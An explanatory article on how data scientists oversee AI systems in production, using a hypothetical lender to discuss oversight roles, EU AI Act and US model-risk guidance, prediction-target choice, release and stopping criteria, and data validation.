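# Data scientists as human overseers of AI systems in production

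## What data scientists oversee in an AI system in production

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system, judge its outputs and can intervene. Banks, hospitals and public agencies rely on it when software makes or influences decisions about people. Much of the work happens away from the screen where someone accepts or rejects the system's individual proposals. Data scientists, who use statistics and code to build, test or evaluate models, decide whether a system is fit for release. They then monitor its behavior over thousands of cases and alert others when it fails. Data engineers, who build and maintain the pipelines that bring data to a model, also take part in oversight because many failures start in the data.

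A system is in production once its outputs affect real users or decisions. A mistake that would have wasted an afternoon of the team's time during development can then lead a lender to reject a loan applicant.

### The parts of a system and who looks after them

A hypothetical lender illustrates what data scientists oversee. It receives 10,000 loan applications a month, and a predictive model gives each one a score, the estimated probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). About 5% of the lender's loans default. The lender finds out which ones only after twelve months, and by then the model has scored another 120,000 applications. The lender also runs an assistant built on a language model (the kind behind chatbots) that answers customers' questions in 20,000 conversations a month.

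In both systems the model is one part among several.

| Part | In the loan system | In the assistant | Who looks after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Gathers the form, bank records and credit history into the columns the model expects | Supplies account details and the lender's policy documents | Data engineer |
| Model | Turns the columns into a probability of default | Writes the reply | Data scientist tests it; machine-learning engineer runs it |
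| Decision rule | Proposes a refusal when the probability is above a cut-off | Passes certain requests, such as complaints, to staff | Data scientist works out the consequences; management chooses |
| Interface | Shows the proposal to a loan officer | Shows the chat to the customer and to a supervisor | Machine-learning engineer maintains it; operator uses it |
| Logs | Record inputs, score, model version, decision and any override | Record what the assistant received, did and returned (a trace) | Data engineer keeps them; data scientist reads them |

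The machine-learning engineer deploys a tested model, keeps it fast and available, and swaps one version for another. An operator is anyone who works with the outputs as they appear, here a loan officer or a customer-service supervisor. Larger lenders add an independent validator, who did not build the model. The validator provides effective challenge, which is critical review by someone with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

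The decision rule is the part most likely to lack an owner. A data scientist can calculate how many defaults and refusals each cut-off would bring, but how much risk the lender should take is a business choice, and each side can easily assume that the other has made it. Job titles do little to clarify who is responsible, since one person in a small firm may do three of these jobs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore define oversight by roles and let one person hold several. When they tried their framework on a hiring system, writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

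### Single decisions and many decisions

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts, changes or overrides individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people monitor a system's behaviour over many cases, then retrain it, redesign it or change the workflow around it. Gaube and colleagues also add a compliance layer, where officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer looks for drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how inputs relate to outcomes, and eventually retrains the model.

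At the lender, loan officers handle real-time oversight. Suppose an applicant's income halved last year and the model's score would lead to a refusal. The officer opens the file, finds a letter about parental leave with a date for the return to work, and approves the loan. No data scientist would have caught this, because the data included the halved income but not the letter explaining it.

Suppose the lender updates its phone app, and the field for "years in current job" starts arriving empty. The pipeline fills the gap with a zero, so the model scores these applicants as if they had just started their jobs, and their estimated risk rises a little. Of the 2,000 people who apply by phone each month, 54% now get a loan instead of 60%, which is 120 fewer than before. An officer who handles 100 of these applications a month would normally approve 60 and now approves 54. Chance alone produces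 a month that low about one time in eight, so the officer has no reason to suspect anything. The data scientist looks at all 2,000 applications, where the normal figure is 1,200 approvals with a standard deviation (the usual size of chance variation) of about 22. A fall of 120 is more than five times that.

An alert officer might still spot the zero in one file by comparing it with a payslip, but assume it was a typing error. Officers therefore need a way to report what they notice to the data scientist. Gaube and colleagues describe operators who flag a risk to the systemic layer when they cannot deal with it themselves. If three officers reported the same odd zero in one week, they would save the data scientist a long search.

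Volume is the other reason to look at many decisions together. Reading all of the assistant's conversations at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time staff. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, checked an AI grader's marks on student answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about working out where the grader was strong or weak and concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were small and recorded participants' experiences, but did not compare how many errors each approach caught. Still, the approach participants came to prefer is close to a data scientist's habit of finding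 the pattern first and then choosing which cases to read.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, puts real-time oversight first. It argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a person can then still step in before an output takes effect. That is a good argument for a self-driving car, or for the applicant on parental leave. It is much weaker for the phone applicants, because their files all reached an officer in time for the officer to step in.

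Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, go further and place much of the data scientist's work outside the definition. They write that an overseer may also monitor system performance or make engineering decisions, but that these tasks "are not themselves part of human oversight". This distinction is hard to maintain, because the same passage includes adjusting a system's parameters among the ways an overseer exerts influence, and data scientists do that every week. Two of the seven authors, Markus Langer and Kevin Baum, also co-wrote the 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues, which lists developers who analyse behaviour over time among those who share in oversight. The wider definition fits the lender better, because under the narrow one nobody who could have found the empty field would count as overseeing the system.

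### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe oversight arrangements by a person's position relative to the "loop" in which a system takes in data, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human over the loop sets the system's purpose and limits, reviews its record and decides whether it should run, but doesn't handle individual cases. Usage varies, and some writers say "in command" instead of "over the loop".

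The lender has all three. Its loan officers are in the loop because an officer must confirm each decision letter before it goes out. The supervisor who follows the assistant's live chats and can take one over is on the loop. Data scientists and the managers who act on their findings are over the loop.

A person with any of these labels may still be unable to oversee the system effectively. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Client advisers were in the loop and had the authority to override its decisions. But according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

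### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. By their definition, oversight is effective when the overseer can do this reliably, which takes four things: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each one is necessary, and together they are sufficient. The paper was written with operators in mind but notes that the definition is broad enough for many roles along the AI pipeline, and it transfers well to data scientists.

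Causal power means that the person can change the system or its effects. Someone with only a broken stop button, or a right to comment that nobody has to heed, lacks it. Statistical experts were in that position in 2020, when the English exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised school grades with an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. As the EDPS recounts, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the work, it met non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. A data scientist at the lender has causal power if they have permission to switch the model off, or if a named manager must respond when they ask for it to be switched off.

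Overseers also need what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Gaube and colleagues divide the monitoring part of this into whether the right information exists, whether the overseer notices it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. A data scientist could fail to notice the phone-app fault on a dashboard that shows only the overall approval rate, because 120 lost loans among 10,000 applications appear as a dip of 1.2 percentage points, which is easy to ignore. The twelve-month wait for defaults is a harder limit, since no dashboard can show an outcome that has not happened yet.

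Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it, which takes an alert mind and the freedom to act. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's attention wanders. The EDPS cites a real case from March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Data scientists seldom have to react in seconds, but an analyst who receives fifty false alarms a week will be similarly inattentive to new alarms by the second month. In its version of the four conditions, the EDPS lists "agency" instead of self-control, meaning that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. This brings the condition close to causal power and leaves out attention.

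An overseer with the power, the knowledge and a clear head may still not want to act. Overseers also need fitting intentions, which means they intend to reduce risk while giving due weight to the other interests involved. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and mismatches often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many passed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations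 than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A data scientist whose bonus depends on launching a model has a similar conflict of interest, which is a major reason to have a separate validator.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough to make a person morally responsible, and they summarize effective oversight as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." If the lender names a data scientist as the owner of a model's risks but gives them no way to halt the model, then on this account the data scientist is not responsible for failing to halt it. The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, however, and Sterz and colleagues do not measure whether overseers who meet them prevent more harm. They also deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because the answer differs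 between a factory robot and a university admissions tool.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among them, so the lender's loan model is high-risk. The assistant probably is not, as long as it only answers questions and plays no part in judging creditworthiness. The lender cannot take its loan model off the high-risk list by having an officer confirm each decision, because human involvement does not affect the classification under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox.

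Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the firms that develop a system) must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

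- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

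Operators can override a particular output, but monitoring for unexpected performance is largely the data scientist's job, because a fault like the empty phone-app field shows up only in the totals. Sterz and colleagues compared this list with their own conditions and found causal power, epistemic access and self-control in it, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also point out that the list covers a system's output but not its input, where the phone-app fault lay. Article 26 partly fills that gap by requiring deployers, the organisations that use a system, to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

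Article 14 refers only to "natural persons", without naming a profession. In an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who this person is. That is fair about job titles, but the European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and, in some circumstances, suspend it. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, so a bank's existing model checks may already do much of what the Act requires.

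None of this binds the lender yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start date of the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is among the uses that get the extra time, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A loan model that goes live in 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years unless its design changes significantly. The amended provision does not specify whether routine retraining on newer data counts as a significant change,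 so data scientists who keep a model up to date will need to find out.

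## Setting the target, the release criteria and the reviewers before building

Before anyone trains a model, the team has to decide what the system is for, what it should predict, what it must beat, what would block its release and who will review it. Later tests don't check these decisions. For example, a lender can test how well a model predicts late payment, but the result won't show whether late payment was the right thing to predict.

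### What the system is for

The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) advises developers to begin with a clear statement of purpose, which then guides the choice of data, methods and tests. The Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued it jointly in April 2026. For the lender, one sentence could be enough: the model estimates, at the time of application, how likely a person is to default on a personal loan within twelve months, and a loan officer uses the estimate to approve or refuse the loan.

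That sentence also rules out some later uses, such as helping the collections department decide which late payers to phone first. The model was trained on applicants, and people who have already missed a payment are a different population. The agencies warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and that even a sound, accurate model can be high-risk if people misapply it.

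For the assistant, the statement also has to list what the system may do. An assistant that tells customers when their next payment is due needs much less control than one that can move the date. In a framework for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the US, similarly notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

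### What it predicts

The target is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. It usually stands in for something harder to measure, and can differ from it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a program offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The health systems wanted the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted medical costs in the coming year.

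The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outsiders seldom see together. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

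Obermeyer and colleagues then compared Black and White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients, and measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar were also worse. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate Black patients' needs.

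To measure the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In this simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. To test the effect of a different target, they separately trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked as highest-risk.

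| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which then accounted for somewhat less of the total cost. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

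There were reasons to choose cost as the target. The program was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind. The problem appeared only when someone took people with equal scores and compared them on a measure closer to the program's purpose. A data scientist can run a version of that check before building anything, by testing whether past patients with equal costs were equally ill.

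The lender has a similar choice. If it defines default as being ninety days late, a borrower who falls behind after losing a job and later repays in full counts the same as one who never pays again. Predicting the amount lost would separate the two borrowers. The lender could also predict profit, but that could favour customers who pay late and run up fees. For the assistant, "conversation closed without staff" is easy to record, but an assistant could score well on it by making customers give up.

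### Whether a prediction should drive the decision

A better target may not be enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction, as the loan model does. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, picked eight with serious consequences, including the US lender Upstart, and checked each against seven objections.

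Their first objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Economists who favour prediction give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain because the umbrella does not change the weather. A loan decision, however, affects whether the borrower defaults. Charging a risky applicant a higher rate makes default more likely because the payments are larger, while a different repayment plan might have prevented it. A model trained on past loans estimates the risk under the terms the lender used to offer, so a loan officer cannot use it to find out which terms would work better.

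Other objections concern the data and the people in it. Upstart learns about repayment only from people it lent to. To improve their scores, applicants open store cards they don't need. A proper appeals process takes staff time that automation was supposed to save. Some outcomes are also hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no criminal-justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. In the same study, a model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

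Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to answer every objection before deployment. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". Their evidence is thinner on lending than on courts or child welfare. For Upstart, they report concrete evidence for only one of the seven objections, the limits to prediction, and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other six. They attribute such gaps to secretive companies and a lack of published research. That may be right, but the case against credit models is still less well established.

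Defenders of prediction reply that an algorithm should be compared with the person who would otherwise decide. Human judgment is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and nobody has to write down what it aims for. The health-care study supports this reply. Doctors could use their own judgment about whom to enroll, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the program were Black. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and selection by predicted illness within those score bands would have made it 26.9%. Changing what the algorithm predicted would have raised the share of Black patients far more than the doctors' judgment did.

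The reply is a good answer to anyone who would rule out prediction altogether, but it helps only developers who have made the comparison. The alternatives include simple formulas as well as people. Wang and colleagues point out that well-designed formulas that can be worked out by hand match machine learning on a range of tasks. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, found that complex models did only slightly better than simpler ones and kept the simpler ones because people could interpret them. The lender can meet most of the burden of proof by naming the alternatives and measuring them.

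### What it must beat, and where to set the cut-off

Suppose the lender plans to replace its loan model with a more complex one. The new model should beat both the current model and a scorecard that adds up points for about ten factors. If it beats only the current model, the lender should use the scorecard.

Comparing them requires a price for each kind of error. Say a default costs the lender 4,000 on average, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs 250 in lost profit. If p is an applicant's probability of default, approval has an expected cost of p × 4,000 and refusal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 250. The lender should approve when approval costs less:

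p × 4,000 < (1 − p) × 250

p × 4,250 < 250

p < 250 / 4,250, or about 5.9%

If a lender earns 250 on a good loan and loses 4,000 on a default, one default wipes out the profit on 16 good loans, so the lender breaks even when one borrower in 17 defaults. An applicant with a 3% risk of default earns the lender 122.50 on average (0.97 × 250 − 0.03 × 4,000), while one with a 10% risk loses it 175. Many software packages use a cut-off of 50% unless someone changes it, and at that setting this lender would refuse almost nobody.

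The cut-off depends only on the ratio between the two costs. It rises to 11.1% if the lender recovers more from defaulters, so that each one costs 2,000, or if it adds another 250 for the lost future business of a customer it wrongly turns away. Either change gives many more people loans, although the model stays the same. The 250 also leaves out the harm to an applicant who is refused, and who may have needed the loan for a car to get to work. Wang and colleagues note that most applications lack any consensus on how to weigh the two kinds of error. Management therefore has to choose the costs, as it chooses the cut-off, and sign off on them.

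The rule also assumes the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If applicants with a score of 5% default 8% of the time, the lender approves them all and loses an average of 90 per loan.

Once the prices are set, the team can specify how much better the candidate must be. The lender approves about 6,000 loans a month, and 300 of them default. A model that replaced 20 of the defaulting borrowers with 20 who repay would bring in 85,000 a month (20 × 4,250). Suppose management decides that a smaller gain would not justify the extra complexity.

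### Release and stopping criteria

The team should write down that requirement and the test period before it sees any results. Suppose the candidate is no better than the current model, so the expected count is still 300 defaults a month. Chance alone moves the monthly count by about 17 in either direction. In any one month, the candidate has about a one-in-eight chance of showing at least 20 fewer defaults. If the team can look at twelve months and then choose which to report, the chance that at least one shows such a drop is about 80%. The best month would typically show about 27 fewer defaults, which the team could mistake for a gain of 115,000.

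Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Someone notices that March was unusual because of a holiday, which may be true, and suggests leaving it out. A requirement of 240 fewer defaults over a full year, with the year named in advance, is much harder to pass by luck. Chance moves the yearly count by only about 59, so a model with no advantage would almost never get there. (This calculation ignores a real difficulty, which is that the lender doesn't know how the people it refused would have repaid.)

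Stopping criteria need the same treatment. Once a model is live, stopping it means admitting a mistake and finding a replacement, often on a busy day, and it is easy to decide to wait for one more week of data. The lender's list might look like this:

| Measure | Blocks release | Stops the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Fewer than 240 avoided over the chosen year, with approvals unchanged | Missed first payments a quarter above forecast for two months in a row |
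| Calibration | More than 7% of applicants scored at 5–6% default | The same result once loans are twelve months old |
| Approval rate | No explanation for a change of more than 4 percentage points in any channel | The same change within a month, with no known cause |
| Review | The validator has an unresolved objection | The validator finds an error that changes decisions |

Missed first payments are on the list because the lender can see them within weeks, while defaults take a year to appear. The approval-rate rule would have caught the phone-app fault, which cut approvals among phone applicants by six points. A limit on differences between groups of applicants also belongs on the list, once the team has chosen how to measure those differences.

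At least one criterion should measure whether the system serves its purpose, not just how well it predicts its target. The health-care algorithm would have passed any test of how well it predicted cost. The threshold for passing each criterion also needs a justification. Wang and colleagues cite a paper on HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, in which an AUC above 0.60 counts as a sign of reasonable performance. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.50. HireVue's models all passed, with scores between 0.68 and 0.81, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence for setting the threshold at 0.60.

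Criteria set this early will sometimes be wrong, and a team that discovers a better measure should be able to use it. The lender can allow changes as long as someone dates them, explains them and gets the validator's agreement before the next results arrive. The lender may also urgently need to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest informing the people affected by the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

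### What the US guidance asks of reviewers

The most detailed part of SR 26-2 covers review. According to its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2 replaces SR 11-7, which had guided American banks since 2011. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A European lender is outside its scope but can still use the method.

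Effective challenge is the central idea in both versions. In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". The 2026 text lists expertise, independence and standing instead, and mentions incentives separately as an example of a conflict of interest between the people who build models and the people who validate them.

How much review a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much the business relies on the output) with purpose. The loan model is highly material because it influences every lending decision. For a less material model, such as one that forecasts how many calls the lender will receive on Monday, the agencies consider it enough to keep the model on record, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more material.

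Validation then has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** covers the design, including assumptions, choice of data and the tests developers ran. A reviewer can question the ninety-day definition of default here, before the team has trained anything.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with what happened. For the lender, this starts with loans that are already at least a year old.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

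A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data, but the agencies still expect it to learn how the model works, validate it and track its results. A vendor's own figures can be too high. Wang and colleagues recount that the health-care company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study measured 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. A hospital that had required an AUC of at least 0.75 on its own patients might have found the problem before using the tool.

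The agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. On the same day, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. The lender's assistant would therefore fall outside it. The OCC partly filled the gap in November with the examiner framework announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI in general, following an executive order.) Under the framework, uses with more serious consequences may call for more independent validation and more direct human oversight. However, Morrison Foerster's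 *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, says the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks.

### Separate validators or colleagues

SR 11-7 went into detail about separate reporting lines, pay and validators' authority to challenge developers. In SR 26-2, the agencies write that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review" and not on organizational structure. Orrick calls this a notable shift. The agencies base the revision on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling, and the guidance doesn't compare how many errors validators catch under each arrangement.

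A separate review team can be slow, know little about the data and arrive so late that changing the target would mean starting again. A colleague on the builder's team can read the code every week and may know, for example, that the phone app changed last month. But outsiders will find it difficult to judge how rigorous the colleague's review is. The colleague also usually shares the builder's manager and deadline, so an objection that delays the launch hurts them both. Separate reporting lines make it easier for a reviewer to object, though they don't ensure that the reviewer is competent.

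Neither arrangement would necessarily have caught the problem with the health-care target, because the whole industry predicted cost. The academics who found it had health records to compare with the scores and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. Whoever employs them, validators trained in the same methods as the developers may accept the same convention.

The lender should therefore have both colleagues and a separate validator review the loan model. Colleagues can check the code and data throughout, and the validator, who can block release, joins while the team is still choosing the target. Someone from outside credit modeling, such as a debt adviser, should also review the definition of default. Colleagues can review the Monday call forecast without a validator. A small firm with no validation team can hire an outside reviewer, but it must give that person access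 to the data and assign a manager who has to answer the reviewer's objections.

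## Checking the data

After a lender settles its target and release criteria, it still has to check whether its data are fit for training and testing a model. Faults in the data are easy to miss because they rarely crash the software. The model returns a score for every applicant, whether the income column holds monthly pay, annual pay or zeros.

### Why data faults surface late

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on projects where errors can hurt people, such as cancer detection, landslide mapping and lending. It uses the term "data cascade" for a data problem that sets off a series of harmful effects later on. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a given project.

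The most common trigger of cascades, reported by 54.7% of interviewees, was that real-world data was messier than the training data. For example, developers trained eye-disease models on clean images, and the models failed in use when images had small specks of dust. Cascades of this type took up to two or three years to appear. The second most common trigger, at 43.4%, was a lack of subject knowledge. One team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers disputed the predictions, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Interviewees also described conflicting rewards (32.1%) and poor documentation between organizations (20.8%).

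The participants were recruited through professional networks and personal contacts and described their own projects, so 92% is not an estimate of how often AI projects go wrong. Their explanation is still plausible. Building models leads to publications and jobs, while data work is slow and hard to show. University courses also mostly use datasets that someone else has already cleaned.

### The checks in order

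The table follows the loan data from supplier to model, with a fault the lender might meet at each point.

| Check | Typical fault | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and permission | Customers shared their bank records for a budgeting app, not for credit scoring | Keep the source, license and legal basis of every column on file; reject columns without them |
| Schema and types | A supplier renames a column, or sends "5 years" instead of 5 | Compare names and types with an agreed list |
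| Ranges and missing values | Zero stands for "unknown" | Set limits for each column; track its gaps and its most common value |
| Duplicates | One person applies by phone and again at a branch | Match on date of birth and similar names |
| Joins | A father's credit history ends up on his son's application | Compare dates of birth across the files; count rows before and after |
| Freshness | Last month's credit file loads again | Compare the newest date inside the file with today's |
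| Labels | Staff record a repaid loan as a default | Have someone re-check a random sample |
| Coverage | The training data contain few self-employed people | Compare the mix of people with that among current applicants |

Permission comes first because data is hard to remove from a trained model. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organizations, many of them in the car industry. One participant described a line fitted through data points, each from one person. Someone can have their point deleted under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but the line may still predict their value. Another participant's team, working on foundation models (large general-purpose models), excluded any data without a permissive license or an explicit contract, however useful it was.

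Small format changes can disrupt a model. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) mentions a language code that changed without notice from "en-us" to "en-US". A person reads both as American English, but a model that matches exact text would treat the second as a new category.

Missing values are harder to find when a placeholder fills the gap. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out with the Austrian postal service, gives the example of 01.01.1900 as a date of birth. It is a valid date, and only how often it appears shows that it is a placeholder. Contradictions between columns need a different test. An Austrian postal code and a town can each be valid but not belong together. The test needs a list of valid pairs, because one code covers nine municipalities and Vienna has 23 codes.

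Simple rules can work well for finding duplicates. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) compared a language model with a rule on 2,194 pairs of product listings. The rule divided the number of words two names shared by the number of distinct words across the two, and counted the pair as a match if the result was about 0.2 or higher. On F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that really match) and recall (the share of real matches found), the rule scored 0.950 and the model 0.948. The model did better at spotting wrong manufacturers, by 0.833 to 0.721, because it could use background knowledge, such as the fact that Symantec makes "SYMC Backup Exec".

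Shrestha tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so the gap on the second task is probably wider today. Fixing such a checker's known errors can also make it miss more cases overall. In the study, a revised prompt fixed 28 of 67 known errors and broke only one of 50 control cases, but it lowered recall across all the pairs from 0.902 to 0.846.

Duplicates do more harm when tables are joined. If the credit bureau's file has two rows for 300 of the lender's 10,000 applicants, the joined table has 10,300 rows and those 300 people count twice. A join can also cause leakage by bringing in records dated after the application, so that the model learns from information it will not have when it is used.

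### Automated validation

Nobody can run all these checks by hand on every batch. Google built a system to automate them, which Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, present as part of treating data as a production asset on a par with the algorithm. Validation of this kind has three steps:

1. **Infer a schema.** Software reads a batch that the team trusts and drafts a list of columns, with the type, allowed values and usual share of gaps for each. A data engineer corrects the draft, because any fault in that batch would otherwise become part of the standard.
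2. **Compare each new batch.** The software checks single rows against the schema, which catches a negative age. It also measures how far the overall distribution of each column has moved since earlier batches.
3. **Alert or block.** The software notifies an engineer of a small departure and stops the batch after a serious one. The engineer then repairs the data or, if the change is real, updates the schema.

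Deciding when to block is hard if a company retrains a model every few hours or days. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), a study at Meta, reports that blocking too often leaves an outdated model in use, but a broken model can replace it if the company blocks too rarely. Testing the retrained model doesn't solve this, because the test data usually come from the same batch and contain the same fault.

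False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose the lender tracks six statistics for each of 40 columns, and each of these 240 checks gives a false alarm one day in a hundred. That makes 2.4 false alarms a day, or about 70 a month. Meta's engineers used to receive an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%. So many of the alerts were false that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method.

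Shankar and colleagues built a replacement that groups columns which tend to move together, so that one fault doesn't set off dozens of alerts. It compares each day's data with many individual earlier days, instead of with yesterday or an average, to allow for weekends. They tried it on two Instagram pipelines with at least 20,000 columns each. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the bad days, its precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method, with a ratio of 2.9 in one pipeline but only 1.3 in the other, where roughly half of all days were bad. Each test covered only about a month. For pipelines with few columns, they suggest that a simple check on missing values may be preferable. The lender could probably manage with limits tuned on its own past data.

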